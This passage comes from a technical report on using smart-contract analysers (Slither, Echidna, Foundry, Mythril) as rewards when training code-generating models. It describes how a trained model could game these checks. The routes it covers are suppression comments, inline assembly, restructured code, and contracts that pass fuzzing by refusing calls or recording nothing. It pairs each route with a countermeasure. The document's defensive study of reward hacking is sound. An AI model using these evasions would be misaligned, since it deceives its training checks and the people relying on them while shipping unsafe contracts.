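| Pays, then subtracts with an underflow check | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Updates the ledger, then pays | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Always reverts | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| Updates, then pays, but on a condition no user can meet | No | No | Yes | 1 |

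The `locked-ether` detector flags contracts that accept ether but have no way to send it out, so Slither should catch the crudest over-restricted vault. However, that vault gets the same number of warnings as the correct one, so only their severity distinguishes the two. The vault with the impossible condition does contain a payment, and its report is identical to the correct vault's, so even severity can't tell them apart.

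Slither gives the vault with the checked subtraction the same report as the vault that an attacker can drain. Specialists have trouble with this case too. Ressi and colleagues' simplest example of reentrancy is a withdrawal function with the same subtraction after the payment. But their labelling rule compares nested calls with the same calls made one after another, and by that rule the function as printed appears to be safe under Solidity 0.8.

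### How often the findings are right

Feist and colleagues tested Slither 0.5.0 against three other static analysers, on reentrancy alone. Only Slither found the bugs behind the thefts from The DAO and SpankChain. They then ran all four tools on the 1,000 contracts with the most transactions. Slither flagged 112, failed on 0.1%, and took 0.79 seconds per contract on average. At that speed, a training pass that ran Slither 64,000 times would take about 14 hours of computing. After reviewing a random sample of at least 50 flagged contracts, they put the false positive rate at 10.9%, counting harmless reentrancy as a false positive. They couldn't measure missed bugs in this second experiment because nobody knew how many the 1,000 contracts contained. Two of the three authors worked at Trail of Bits.

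Ghaleb and Pattabiraman (2020), in *How Effective are Smart Contract Analysis Tools*, solved that problem by planting the bugs themselves. Their program, SolidiFI, inserted 9,369 bugs of seven types into 50 published contracts, wherever the syntax allowed. Slither 0.6.9 caught all 1,343 reentrancy bugs and all 1,336 misuses of `tx.origin`, the address that started the transaction. A contract that uses `tx.origin` to identify its owner will also accept calls from a malicious contract if the owner calls that contract. Slither did worse on two other types, misreporting or missing 537 of 1,381 timestamp bugs and 457 of 1,374 failed calls that the code ignored. It usually flagged the right line under another name, and left only 1 timestamp bug and 128 ignored failed calls entirely unreported.

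Slither had a perfect score for reentrancy, but it also made 79 reentrancy reports in places where SolidiFI had planted no bugs. Ghaleb and Pattabiraman checked a random 20 of these by hand and estimated from that sample that 71 of the 79 were false alarms.

Ressi and colleagues tested a much more recent version, 0.11.3, on two collections they labelled by hand. The larger one has 432 contracts, mostly written for old compilers. Slither found 95% of the reentrant contracts, and 88% of its warnings were correct. The smaller one has 143 short contracts in modern Solidity, built to isolate difficult cases. Slither found 82% of the reentrant contracts in this collection, and only 71% of its warnings were correct, which implies about 13 missed bugs and 24 false alarms. Slither still had the best combined score of the conventional tools on both collections.

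Part of that gap comes from disagreement over what counts as reentrancy. Ressi and colleagues class every use of `delegatecall`, which runs another contract's code on the caller's data, as vulnerable. They also count *read-only reentrancy*, in which an attacker interrupts one contract halfway through an update and exploits a second contract that reads the outdated figures. They found that tools often treat these read-only calls as harmless, and the calls are among the variants Slither most often got wrong.

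### Suppression comments

No published training study reports a Solidity model that learned to remove findings with suppression comments, assembly or restructured code. The closest observed case is in PrefGen, where deleting a callback removed both the warning and a feature. However, tool documentation and robustness tests do show how a model rewarded for passing Slither could avoid warnings without making its code safer.

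Slither lets developers silence findings that they consider false. According to Trail of Bits' *Usage*, a comment can switch off a detector for the next line or for a marked stretch of code. An annotation on a variable can declare that calls made through it are safe from reentrancy. In triage mode, the user picks findings to hide, and Slither saves the choices in a file for later runs.

An auditor needs these features, but in a training run they let the model suppress warnings about its own code. A suppression comment takes only a few tokens and leaves the contract's behaviour unchanged, so it won't make any unit test fail. Models have presumably seen such comments in public code. Developers already worry about the equivalent in other languages. thai-lint's *Lazy Ignores Linter* documents a program that searches for unjustified suppressions added by AI coding agents, mainly in Python and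 TypeScript. It doesn't report how often agents add them, and it doesn't cover models trained on Slither's output.

The remedy is to strip all comments from a copy of the contract, analyse the copy and deliver the original. Slither also has a `show_ignored_findings` setting, but this may not be enough for the reentrancy annotation, which changes what the analysis assumes about a variable and so may leave no ignored finding to show. Each run should also start in a clean directory with a fixed configuration, so that any settings or saved triage file in the model's output can't affect the analysis.

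Stripping comments brings back warnings that an auditor had rightly dismissed, which matters if the model is extending an existing project. A few detectors also depend on comments. `protected-vars` uses an annotation that names the access control for a variable, and checks that every function that writes the variable has that control. Without the annotation, it has nothing to check. `rtlo` searches for a control character that makes code appear in a misleading order, and in Trail of Bits' example that character is inside comments. A reward designer can keep these detectors by running Slither on both the original and stripped code and combining the findings, which doubles the computing time.

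### Inline assembly

Solidity allows blocks of assembly, in which the programmer writes low-level EVM instructions directly. Code in these blocks can refer to stored data by its numbered position instead of by a variable's name. The reentrancy rule depends on establishing that a read and a later write concern the same variable, which is harder without the name. Feist and colleagues note the same difficulty when comparing SlithIR with a lower-level language that represents storage this way.

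Slither analyses assembly unless the user sets the `skip_assembly` option, but analysers that work on source code have traditionally supported assembly only partly. Ressi and colleagues' difficult cases include no assembly variants, so their error rates don't cover errors caused by assembly.

Several detectors are designed for assembly. `incorrect-shift` finds shift instructions with their operands reversed, and two others find return statements that would stop execution unexpectedly. A reentrancy bug need not contain any of these mistakes. The `assembly` detector reports that a contract contains assembly, with High confidence but only Informational severity. A developer who filters out Informational findings to reduce noise will therefore lose the only warning that other detectors may have missed part of the contract.

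A reward can use this detector as a gate and reject contracts with assembly, but a blanket ban would exclude many contracts. *A Study of Inline Assembly in Solidity Smart Contracts* found it in 23% of 6.8 million deployed contracts, and its use had become more widespread over time. A narrower rule would permit assembly in a fixed set of imported libraries and reject it in code that the model writes, unless the prompt calls for it. The vault doesn't need assembly. The gate becomes more important if the reward also favours low gas use. Saving gas is a common reason to write assembly, so training would then push the model towards it even if the security score didn't.

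### Restructured code

The read, the payment and the write that make up a reentrancy bug can be spread across helper functions, parent contracts, libraries and modifiers (wrappers that run code before or after a function). Programmers organise code this way for good reasons, so a model could drift towards structures that Slither handles badly without its code looking suspicious.

Ressi and colleagues list the code variants that four leading tools most often got wrong. Moving code into helper functions is on the lists for Aderyn, Mythril and Oyente+, but not on Slither's. Slither had trouble with modifiers and with state changes placed inside a larger statement.

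Tran and Vo (2024), in *Impact of Code Transformation on Detection of Smart Contract Vulnerabilities*, tested rewriting more directly. They changed the form of SolidiFI's bugs in ways meant to preserve what the code does, then injected them again. Slither caught every reentrancy bug in its original form, but missed 131 of 1,235 (10.6%) after a rewrite that reversed the condition of each `if` statement and swapped its branches. Turning `if` statements into loops caused only two misses with one kind of loop and none with the other. Slither missed all 1,336 `tx.origin` bugs once the code copied the value into another variable before using it, although Slither's data-flow analysis is designed to follow values through assignments. Tran and Vo report a miss rate of up to 100% for reentrancy, but their results show that rate only for `tx.origin`.

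Slither apparently misses a few forms of the bug wherever they occur, and training can exploit such a consistent gap. When Tran and Vo planted each of 30 branch-swapped snippets in just one place, Slither missed three, almost the same share as when they planted them in every possible place.

Trail of Bits closes some gaps by adding detectors. NewReleases' *pypi slither-analyzer 0.11.5* reports that version 0.11.5, from January 2026, added `reentrancy-balance`. Foundry's *Reentrancy through stale contract balance checks* describes Foundry's rule of the same name, which looks for functions that save the contract's ether balance, make an external call and then compare the current balance with the saved one. Suppose the vault also offered loans that the borrower must return within the same call. A borrower could "return" the ether by calling `deposit` during the loan. The balance check would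 pass, and the ledger would credit the borrower with other users' money. A rule that looks for writes to stored variables after the external call could miss this, because the loan function need not make any.

The three main countermeasures work best in combination. One is to rewrite contracts in a standard form before analysing them. Ressi and colleagues did this as the first step of their labelling. They replaced each call to a local function with that function's code, and did the same for modifiers and inherited code. They designed the labelling procedure for human analysts, but a program could do this step. The step cannot remove calls to other contracts whose code is unavailable.

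Another is to generate several equivalent versions of each candidate and require Slither to give the same result for all of them. With four rewrites, each candidate needs five runs, and the 14 hours of computing become 70. Combining the warnings from all versions would also combine their false alarms, so it may be better to treat disagreement as inconclusive and pass the contract to another tool. The rewrites must also be truly equivalent, and not all of Tran and Vo's are. One replaces `a / b` with `1 / (b / a)`. Solidity discards fractions when it divides integers, so `6 / 3` gives 2, but in the rewritten version `3 / 6` gives 0 and the contract then reverts on a division by zero. (They applied this group of rewrites only to arithmetic bugs, so it doesn't affect the Slither results above.)

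The remaining option is to check the bytecode as well, since compilation removes variable names and much of the source's layout. *Insecurity Through Obscurity (2025)* reports that changes to layout and data flow did not prevent existing tools such as Mythril from detecting the bugs in 65 vulnerable contracts. *Following Devils' Footprint (2025)* found a bytecode-based detector of price manipulation similarly robust to such changes, but its test left out changes to control flow because the program meant to make them didn't work.

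A tool can miss most bugs even when rewriting the code doesn't change its results. In Tran and Vo's experiment, Mythril missed about 83.5% of the planted reentrancy bugs both before and after the branch swap. Adding Mythril to the reward might catch some bugs that Slither misses, but it would also introduce Mythril's own errors and take much longer to run.

A language model could also review the code. On Ressi and colleagues' difficult cases, the open-weight model gpt-oss found 75% of the reentrant contracts, compared with Slither's 82%, but 98% of its warnings were correct. It therefore looks more promising for filtering out Slither's false alarms than for finding the reentrant contracts Slither misses.

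### When correct code gets a warning

In *Slither*, Trail of Bits recommends the tool for quick triage before an audit and for continuous scanning, where developers can review the warnings. In training, false alarms become a larger problem as the generator gets better.

In Ressi and colleagues' results for the larger collection, Slither flagged 95% of the reentrant contracts and about 5% of the safe ones. Most of the warnings were correct because 28% of the collection was reentrant. If the same rates held for 1,000 generated contracts, of which only 20 were reentrant, Slither would flag 19 of those 20, but also 49 of the 980 safe contracts. Nearly three quarters of the penalties would then fall on contracts without the bug.

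These penalties would fall mainly on certain designs, such as contracts that prevent reentrancy with a lock. The lock rejects a second call until the first has finished, so the contract can safely update its records after a payment. Ressi and colleagues found that tools differ in whether they treat such locks as adequate protection. If the tool in the reward doesn't recognise a lock, training will push the model away from using that lock.

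A model that learns to avoid certain warnings can write worse contracts. The repaired vault still gets an Informational finding because it pays with `call`. It could avoid this finding by paying with `transfer`, which Solidity treats as a separate operation. But `transfer` limits the gas available to the recipient, so users whose accounts are contracts that need more gas to receive ether could no longer withdraw.

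Giving such warnings a small weight doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the prompt asks for a vault that releases deposits after a certain date. The contract has to read the block's timestamp, and Slither has a detector for that. If all candidates in a GRPO group get the same warning, the warning has no effect. But suppose three of four candidates include the date check and score 0.8, while the fourth leaves it out and scores 1. The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so the three faithful candidates get an advantage of −0.58 and the fourth gets +1.73. If the penalty were 0.01 instead of 0.2, the advantages would be the same, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A test that tries to withdraw before the release date would reverse the ranking, provided that failing it lowers the score by more than the warning does.

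## What does invariant fuzzing test, and why do contracts that refuse most calls pass it?

Slither analyzes a contract's source code, so rewriting the code can change the result even if the contract behaves the same. Echidna and Foundry use invariant fuzzing, which runs the contract through long series of random calls and checks after each call whether a stated invariant still holds. This can distinguish the drainable vault from the harmless one with the checked subtraction, which Slither can't do. But a call that reverts changes nothing, so it can't break an invariant, and a contract can therefore pass by rejecting calls.

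### Random calls, stored inputs and shrinking

A fuzzing campaign consists of many sequences of calls. For each call, the fuzzer picks a function, a sender and arguments, runs the call, and then checks the invariant. It restores the contract's starting state before the next sequence. The defaults below come from Foundry's *Testing* and from *Configuration options* in Echidna's documentation.

| Default setting | Foundry | Echidna |
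| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequences | 256 | 500 |
| Calls per sequence | 500 | 100 |
| Calls in total | 128,000 | 50,000 |
| Coverage guidance | Off | On |
| Time that passes between calls | None | Up to a week |
| Attempts to shrink a failing sequence | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Completely random arguments would rarely satisfy a condition that compares an input with a stored number. Both fuzzers therefore keep a dictionary of promising values, such as numbers from the source code and the contract's storage. In invariant tests, Foundry takes 80% of its values from this dictionary.

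Coverage guidance helps the fuzzer reach code that needs several calls in the right order. The fuzzer records which branches each sequence of calls takes. When a sequence takes a new branch, the fuzzer saves it to a collection called the corpus and later generates variations on it. According to Foundry's *Advanced Testing*, these variations include splicing two saved sequences together, repeating part of one, replacing its beginning or end, and inserting values that the contract used in comparisons during an earlier run. Foundry uses coverage guidance only if the user specifies a corpus directory.

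When a sequence of calls breaks the invariant, the fuzzer shrinks it by removing and simplifying calls as long as the shortened sequence still breaks the invariant. A developer reading 3 calls instead of 500 will find the bug much sooner. The reward depends only on whether the invariant broke, so a training run can skip shrinking to save time, unless it also shows the failing calls to the model.

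A pass means only that the fuzzer found no counterexample. Trail of Bits, which develops Echidna, is less careful about this in its catalogue entry, *Echidna*, which describes the tool as best for "Proving a contract holds its invariants before mainnet". The company's newer fuzzer, Medusa, has the same limitation, although its *Unleashing Medusa* (2025) presents the tool as faster and easier to scale.

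### The chance of missing a bug

Suppose that each random sequence triggers a certain bug with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *N* sequences all miss it is

(1 − p)ᴺ

| Chance per sequence (*p*) | 256 sequences | 500 sequences | 50,000 sequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 8% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 77% | 61% | practically 0 |
| 0.0001 | 97% | 95% | 0.7% |

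Echidna's default limit is 50,000 calls, or 500 sequences of 100 calls each. A campaign of that size misses the rarest bug in the table 95% of the time. To run 50,000 sequences, the user would have to raise the limit to 5 million calls.

The table doesn't show which fuzzer is better. Foundry's sequences are five times as long, so the same bug will usually have a higher *p* in Foundry. Coverage guidance also makes sequences depend on earlier ones, which generally helps the fuzzer.

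Rare detection adds noise to training. Suppose all eight candidates in a GRPO group contain the same bug, each call sequence triggers it with probability *p* = 0.0001, and the fuzzer runs 256 sequences on each candidate. The fuzzer will catch at least one candidate in nearly one group in five. If it catches exactly one, that candidate gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, although all eight have the same fault.

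Stored inputs can reduce this noise. Foundry saves a corpus and any failing sequences, and its *Fuzz Corpus Workflow* recommends replaying stored inputs separately from the search for new ones. If all candidates for a prompt have the same functions, a sequence that breaks one candidate can be replayed against the other seven with almost no extra compute. Echidna has been able to reload a saved corpus since at least 2020, according to Trail of Bits' *An Echidna for all Seasons* (2020).

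Fixing the random seed is a less satisfactory solution. The benchmark *SolEval* (2025), which checks generated functions with unit tests and several kinds of fuzzing in Foundry, uses a fixed seed of 666 to make its results reproducible. This suits a benchmark, but over a long training run it would keep the fuzzer from trying many inputs that other seeds would produce, so it is better to change the seed regularly and record it.

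### What the fuzzer needs to find the reentrancy bug

As a Foundry test, the vault's solvency invariant looks like this:

```solidity
function invariant_solvent() public view {
    uint256 total = 0;
    for (uint256 i = 0; i < accounts.length; i++) {
        total += vault.balances(accounts[i]);
    }
    assertGe(address(vault).balance, total);
}
```

Solidity can't list the entries of a mapping, so the test needs its own list, `accounts`, of everyone who may deposit. To keep that list complete, developers put a contract called a handler between the fuzzer and the vault. The fuzzer calls the handler's functions with random numbers, and the handler turns these into sensible calls from known accounts. The example handler in Foundry's *Invariant Testing* has ten accounts with 100 ether each and limits every deposit to between 0.01 and 10 ether. Without a handler, most deposits would contain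 no ether, because by default Foundry attaches ether to only 15% of its calls to functions that accept it.

The handler, the invariant and the rest of the test setup make up the harness. The drainable vault would pass a harness built like Foundry's example, however long the campaign ran, because all ten accounts are plain ones that never call back. In the formula, *p* is zero, so the chance of missing the bug is 100% for every *N*.

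The harness needs an account that is itself a contract:

```solidity
contract Attacker {
    Vault immutable vault;
    bool entered;

    constructor(Vault v) { vault = v; }

    function deposit() external payable {
        vault.deposit{value: msg.value}();
    }

    function attack() external { vault.withdrawAll(); }

    receive() external payable {
        if (entered) return;
        entered = true;
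        vault.withdrawAll();  // calls back during the payment
        entered = false;
    }
}
```

The handler gets two more functions, one that deposits through the attacker and one that calls `attack`, and the attacker's address goes into `accounts`. A short sequence of calls can now break the invariant. Alice deposits 3 ether and the attacker deposits 1, so the vault holds 4. The attack makes the vault pay 1 ether twice and then set the attacker's balance to zero. The vault now holds 2 ether but owes Alice 3. This attacker calls back only once per attack. One that continued until the vault was empty would steal more, but with a small deposit and a large vault balance it could hit the EVM's limit on nested calls, which would revert the whole theft.

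Foundry can also imitate such an attacker by itself with its `call_override` setting, which inserts random calls back into the tested contracts whenever they make an external call. The setting is off by default. Using the `prank` command to pretend that a call came from a contract's address is riskier. Echidna's developers warn that this can cause false positives, according to the copy of their release notes on Ecosyste.ms.

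With the attacker in place, the fuzzer correctly passes the vault with the checked subtraction. The attack reverts, the vault loses nothing, and the invariant holds. Rewriting the source code would change that result only if it changed what the contract does.

### Why the vault that never pays passes

The vault whose withdrawals always revert passes the same test. Deposits raise its ether balance and its ledger by the same amount, and withdrawals, including the attacker's, change neither, so no sequence of calls will break the invariant.

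The same reasoning covers much subtler cases. Take any vault and add a condition that rejects some of its calls. The calls it still accepts do what they did before, and the rejected ones do nothing, so the restricted vault can't reach any state that the original couldn't. It therefore satisfies every invariant that the original satisfies, and perhaps some that the original breaks. Adding restrictions can raise a score based on invariants but never lower it, and in training this pushes the model towards contracts that refuse more. (A prover has a related weakness, rules that pass because no execution meets their assumptions.)

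Refusals also make the remaining bugs harder to find. An older edition of Foundry's *Invariant Testing* explains that a reverted call still uses up one of the sequence's calls. Suppose a bug requires three particular calls to succeed, and one sequence in ten makes them in the right order. If the contract accepts each of the three a tenth of the time, *p* drops from 0.1 to 0.0001, and the chance that 256 sequences miss the bug rises from almost zero to 97%. An attacker, however, can read the code and work out which calls the contract accepts.

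Foundry's invariant tests set `fail_on_revert` to `false` by default, so the fuzzer counts a reverted call and continues. If the setting is `true`, the first revert fails the test. The table shows the results for five vaults, using the harness with the attacker and assuming that the fuzzer finds any failure that exists.

| Version of the vault | `false` | `true` | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
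| Pays, then sets the balance to zero | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Pays, then subtracts with an underflow check | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Updates the ledger, then pays | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Withdrawals always revert | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Deposits never reach the ledger | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Neither setting is right for every vault. With `true`, the vault with the checked subtraction fails the test because the attacker's call reverts, as it should. Many contracts have to reject some calls, such as a withdrawal of more than the caller owns. A developer who sets `fail_on_revert` to `true` must keep the handler from making such calls, and then the campaign no longer tests whether the contract rejects them. Foundry's example handler never requests more than the caller's balance.

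The last vault in the table has a `deposit` function with an empty body, so it takes the ether and records nothing. Every balance in its ledger stays at zero, so the vault is always solvent, and `withdrawAll` successfully sends each user zero ether. The invariant relies on this ledger, which the model wrote as part of the contract.

By default, Foundry also reports how many calls to each function ran, how many reverted, and how many the test discarded. These metrics reveal the vault that always reverts, since all its withdrawals appear as reverts, but not the vault with the empty ledger, which never reverts. Foundry's example handler reads the user's balance from the vault and returns early if it is zero. With the empty-ledger vault, it would never try to withdraw, yet the report would still show many successful calls to the handler's `withdraw` function. The guide's extra call counter is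 at the top of that function and would also count these skipped withdrawals, so a counter used for a reward belongs after the call to the vault.

A high revert count can also come from the harness. With Foundry's defaults, no time passes during a campaign, so the vault that releases deposits only after a certain date will revert every withdrawal if that date is in the future. The metrics for a correct vault would then look the same as for one that never pays out. Echidna lets up to a week pass between calls, and Foundry also lets time pass if the user sets `max_time_delay`.

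### Testing that legitimate calls succeed

A simple unit test, in which Alice deposits 3 ether and must get 3 ether back, already catches both useless vaults. It covers only one amount and one order of events, though, and a model trained against it could learn to satisfy little more than that. The handler can make the same check after every random withdrawal if it keeps its own record of what each user should receive:

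```solidity
mapping(address => uint256) public owed;  // the harness's record
uint256 public unpaid;                    // wrong or missing payments

function withdrawAll(uint256 seed) external {
    address user = users[seed % users.length];
    uint256 held = user.balance;
    vm.prank(user);
    try vault.withdrawAll() {} catch {}
    if (user.balance != held + owed[user]) unpaid++;
    owed[user] = 0;
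}
```

The handler's `deposit` function adds each successful deposit to `owed`, which Foundry's documentation would call a ghost variable. Another invariant requires `unpaid` to stay at zero. This invariant covers ordinary users, not the attacker, so the checked subtraction causes no trouble. With `fail_on_revert` left at `false`, the harness now classifies all five vaults correctly.

A vault that rejects every deposit would still pass, because it never owes anyone anything. The harness therefore also needs a minimum success rate for each function. If the handler makes only legitimate deposits, the minimum can be 100%. If it also makes calls that a good contract should reject, the right minimum depends on how many of those it makes.

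A time limit can also let a slow contract pass after hardly any testing. Foundry ends the campaign when time runs out, even if it has completed few sequences, and according to Foundry, a single call with a very long loop can use up all the time. Echidna caps each call at 12.5 million gas by default, while Foundry allows about a billion unless the user sets a lower limit. A reward should set a low gas cap per call and treat a campaign that completes too few sequences as inconclusive.

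### Comparing with a reference contract

If a trusted contract for the same task exists, it can supply the missing standard. The harness sends the same calls to both contracts, and the candidate's acceptance rate is the share of calls accepted by the reference that the candidate also accepts:

acceptance rate = calls accepted by both / calls accepted by the reference

Suppose the reference accepts 400 deposits and 100 withdrawals. The vault that never pays accepts only the 400 deposits, so its rate is 400/500, or 80%. Another candidate works correctly but rejects the half of the deposits that exceed 5 ether. It accepts 200 deposits and 100 withdrawals, so its rate is 60% and it ranks below the vault that never pays. Separate rates for each function avoid this. The vault that never pays gets 100% for deposits and 0% for withdrawals, while the other gets 50% and 100%, so a reward based on each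 contract's lowest rate ranks the working vault higher.

Once a candidate rejects a deposit that the reference accepts, the two contracts are in different states, and later disagreements may only be consequences of the first. The simplest remedy is to end the sequence there and start another. The harness should also count calls that only the candidate accepts, such as a withdrawal by someone other than the owner. The vault with the empty ledger has an acceptance rate of 100%, so the harness must also compare what the calls do.

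Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Smart Contract Generation*, made such comparisons on a large scale with SolBench, a benchmark of 28,825 functions from 7,604 deployed contracts. A model gets a function's comment and signature, along with some of the preceding code, and writes the body. Diffusc then generates a test contract that passes identical inputs to the original and the new version, and Echidna searches for an input on which they differ. The test also covers other functions and variables that the rewritten function affects. This method, called differential fuzzing, needs no hand-written invariant.

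Among functions that compiled, the pass rates look almost too good. With up to 4,000 tokens of preceding code, 86.51% of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's functions compiled and 86.27% passed, so 99.7% of those that compiled also counted as correct. The share was also above 99% for 11 of the other 13 models, and about 92% and 95% for two versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Chen, Qin and colleagues attribute most failures to missing context, such as names that the model had to guess.

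In *SolContractEval*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gap. They collected 124 real contracts and replayed the first 1,000 transactions of each on the generated version. The generated version passed if it matched the original's successes and reverts, return values, events and important stored values. When the same Qwen model wrote one function at a time, 92.12% of its functions compiled and 71.15% passed, or 77% of those that compiled. Whole contracts were harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the six models tested, and 85.48% of its contracts compiled but 40.65% passed.

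Part of the difference between the benchmarks must come from the functions they test. SolBench leaves out functions that failed in its test environment, often because they needed an owner's address or other stored data. That filter removed about 90% of the functions in most contract categories. Ye and colleagues also required matching events, so a function that moved the money correctly could still fail. But Echidna may have missed real differences in SolBench, especially in functions whose behaviour depends on earlier calls. A reward built the same way would be weakest on code with owners, balances and permissions, where contracts most need testing.

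Replaying real transactions is a good way to measure acceptance, because the successful ones are calls that users wanted to make. A vault that never pays out would fail at the first successful withdrawal in the history. For training, requiring all 1,000 transactions to match is probably too strict, since a contract with one small deviation gets a reward of zero, the same as one that does nothing. Using the acceptance rate as the reward would give partial credit.

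Neither kind of comparison can make the candidate safer than its reference. If the reference vault pays before updating its ledger, a candidate with the same bug will match it on every call. A history of ordinary transactions won't reveal the bug either, though replayed attacks can. The attacker contract and the solvency invariant are therefore still necessary. New designs have no reference, but training examples can have one. SmartCoder-R1's training examples did, so Yu and colleagues could have included such a comparison in their reward.

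### When a model adds the restrictions

Eshghie, Morello and colleagues (2025), in *FLAMES*, measured how often extra conditions stop attacks and how often they break contracts. They removed conditions from `require` statements in real contracts and trained CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, to fill them in. The resulting model, FLAMES, adds new `require` statements at places the user selects in a function, without information about what kind of vulnerability the function might have.

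The FLAMES evaluation used 108 vulnerable contracts, each with a working exploit and a set of functional tests. The researchers selected the vulnerable function in each contract themselves. FLAMES then produced three versions of each contract, 324 in total, by adding a condition at the function's start, at its end, or in both places. The best setting stopped 22 of the 108 exploits (20.4%) with all functional tests still passing, compared with 16 for CodeLlama without the training.

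Across all three placements, 220 of the 324 versions (67.9%) kept their functionality, but only about 63 of those, roughly a fifth of all versions, also stopped the exploit. Failure to compile probably explains few of the 104 broken versions, since 96.7% of the model's conditions compiled in a separate experiment. Nobody had rewarded this model for refusing calls. A reward that checked only whether the exploit still worked would have given credit to any broken version that blocked it.

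The results for reentrancy suggest how restrictions add up. FLAMES fixed 7 of 26 such contracts with a condition at the start of the function, but only 3 with conditions at both ends. An additional condition can't make a blocked attack possible again. If the conditions at the start were the same in both cases, the ones at the end must have broken at least four contracts that had been working. (A version of FLAMES trained on fewer examples went the other way, from 1 to 7.)

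Some conditions were nearly right. In one contract, the developer had required buyers to pay at least the price, but the model required exactly the price, so any overpayment reverts. In another, the user needed a token balance of at least `_amount`, but the model required `_amount * 1e18`. If `_amount` is already in the token's smallest unit, practically nobody could meet that condition.

Functional tests can miss such faults, and one of the 220 versions that passed is probably an example. The contract is a vault with the familiar reentrancy bug, and the model added this line at the end of its withdrawal function:

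```solidity
require(balances[msg.sender] >= MinDeposit);
```

Eshghie and colleagues present it as a condition that fails to stop the attack but leaves ordinary withdrawals unaffected. However, the line runs after the function has subtracted the withdrawal from the user's balance, so unless `MinDeposit` is zero, a user who tries to withdraw everything gets a revert, and the last part of every deposit stays in the vault for good. A test that withdraws only part of a large balance would pass, but a comparison with the original contract would show the difference at an ordinary user's first full withdrawal.

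## What does Mythril's silence mean when its search runs out of time?

Invariant fuzzing can miss a bug that only a few inputs trigger. Symbolic execution runs a contract with symbols instead of numbers, so a single run covers every input that takes the same path through the code. Mythril is the most popular tool of this type for Ethereum. About half of the 150 developers and auditors whom Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali surveyed for *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* (2026) had used it. Mythril can run out of time before it has followed every path, because the number of paths can grow very fast. If it has found nothing by then, its report can look the same as that of a complete search.

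### The vault with symbols for numbers

Suppose a vault already in use holds V ether and owes L in total, and the attacker's own balance is b. A symbolic executor runs `withdrawAll` leaving these values unknown. At each branch, it follows both sides and records what must be true for the run to go each way. The conditions along one path together form its path condition.

Suppose the receiver calls `withdrawAll` once more during the payment. In the drainable vault, both calls read b and both pay it, so the vault ends with V − 2b ether and owes L − b. The executor passes these conditions to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy all of them at once:

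- V ≥ L ≥ b > 0 (the vault starts solvent)
- 2b ≤ V (both payments succeed)
- V − 2b < L − b (the vault ends insolvent)

One solution is b = 1, L = 2 and V = 2, which leaves the vault empty and still owing 1 ether. Anyone can replay this attack: Alice deposits 1 ether, then the attacker deposits 1 and withdraws with one callback.

In the repaired vault, the second call reads a balance of zero, so the vault ends with V − b and owes L − b. It would be insolvent only if V were less than L, which contradicts the first condition. In the vault with the checked subtraction, the outer call succeeds only if b is zero, which the first condition also rules out. In both cases the solver proves that no input leads to insolvency along this path. Proving that the whole contract stays solvent requires the same result for every other path.

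### Modules and limits

*Annotary* (2019) explains that Mythril represents unknown values as 256-bit symbols and checks each state it reaches for known vulnerability patterns. When a detection module finds a pattern, the solver Z3 searches for concrete inputs that lead to that state. *Vulnerabilities of smart contracts and mitigation schemes* (2024) lists fourteen types of problem that Mythril can find, including ether that anyone can withdraw, failing assertions, and state changes after an external call. Mythril reports each finding with the transactions that trigger it.

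Mythril checks for reentrancy without simulating the attacker's callback. *Detecting Token Systems on Ethereum* (2018), which used an early version, reports that when a contract called another, the engine replaced the return value with an unrestricted symbol and continued without examining the outside code. Mythril's reentrancy module looks for access to stored data after an external call, so it would probably flag the harmless vault with the checked subtraction, as Slither does.

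*Open-World Assertion Checking for Smart Contracts via Game Semantics* (2025) tested Mythril 0.24.8 on 23 contracts with reentrancy bugs and on repaired versions of the same contracts. Mythril flagged 21 of the vulnerable contracts and 21 of the repaired ones. Some of the false alarms may be due to assertions the researchers had added to the contracts, because an assertion that reads the ledger after a payment also accesses stored data after an external call.

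Mythril's published source code sets these default limits:

| Limit | Default |
| --- | --- |
| Transactions in a row | 2 |
| Repetitions of a loop | 3 |
| Depth of the search | 128 |
| Depth of nested calls | 3 |
| Total time | 24 hours |
| Time for one solver query from a detection module | 10 seconds |
| Time for creating the contract | 10 seconds |

The documentation doesn't match the code in places. Mythril's *Security Analysis* guide gives the depth as 22, and a tutorial gives the number of transactions as three. A training run should therefore set every limit explicitly.

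Any of these limits can cause Mythril to miss a bug. In Mythril's tutorial, the tool misses a failing assertion when limited to three transactions and is meant to find it when allowed four. The attack on the vault above takes three transactions if the vault starts empty, so a search limited to two would miss it even if it modelled the callback.

### How paths multiply

A function with ten independent `if` statements has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. Each path can leave the contract in a different state, and a second call can start from any of those states, so two calls have 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 paths. If each path took a tenth of a second, the search would take 29 hours, longer than Mythril's default limit. A third call would bring the number of paths above a billion.

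Ten `require` statements create far fewer paths. A failed `require` reverts the call, so one call has ten paths that fail and one that succeeds. Only the successful path leads to a second call with a new starting state, so two calls have 21 paths in total. A contract that rejects calls is therefore much faster to search than one that handles many different cases.

Tools can skip a pair of calls when the second reads nothing that the first wrote, because running them in sequence reveals nothing new. *MPro* (2019) used this kind of pruning on 100 real contracts. With a ten-minute limit, the Mythril of the time ran out of time on more than twice as many contracts as MPro did. Mythril now prunes by data dependency unless the user turns this off.

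Several ordinary features of Solidity make the search harder:

- Loops add a branch for every repetition. If a loop runs at most three times and contains one `if` statement, it has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 paths. With up to ten repetitions it has 2,047. Mythril's default limit avoids most of this work but misses anything that first goes wrong on the fourth repetition.
- Solidity finds a user's entry in `balances` by hashing the user's address, and a solver can't work backwards from a hash. If two callers are both unknown, the executor must also consider that they may be the same user. Another symbolic executor, greed, has a setting for computing a hash only when its input has a single possible value, according to greed's *Options*.
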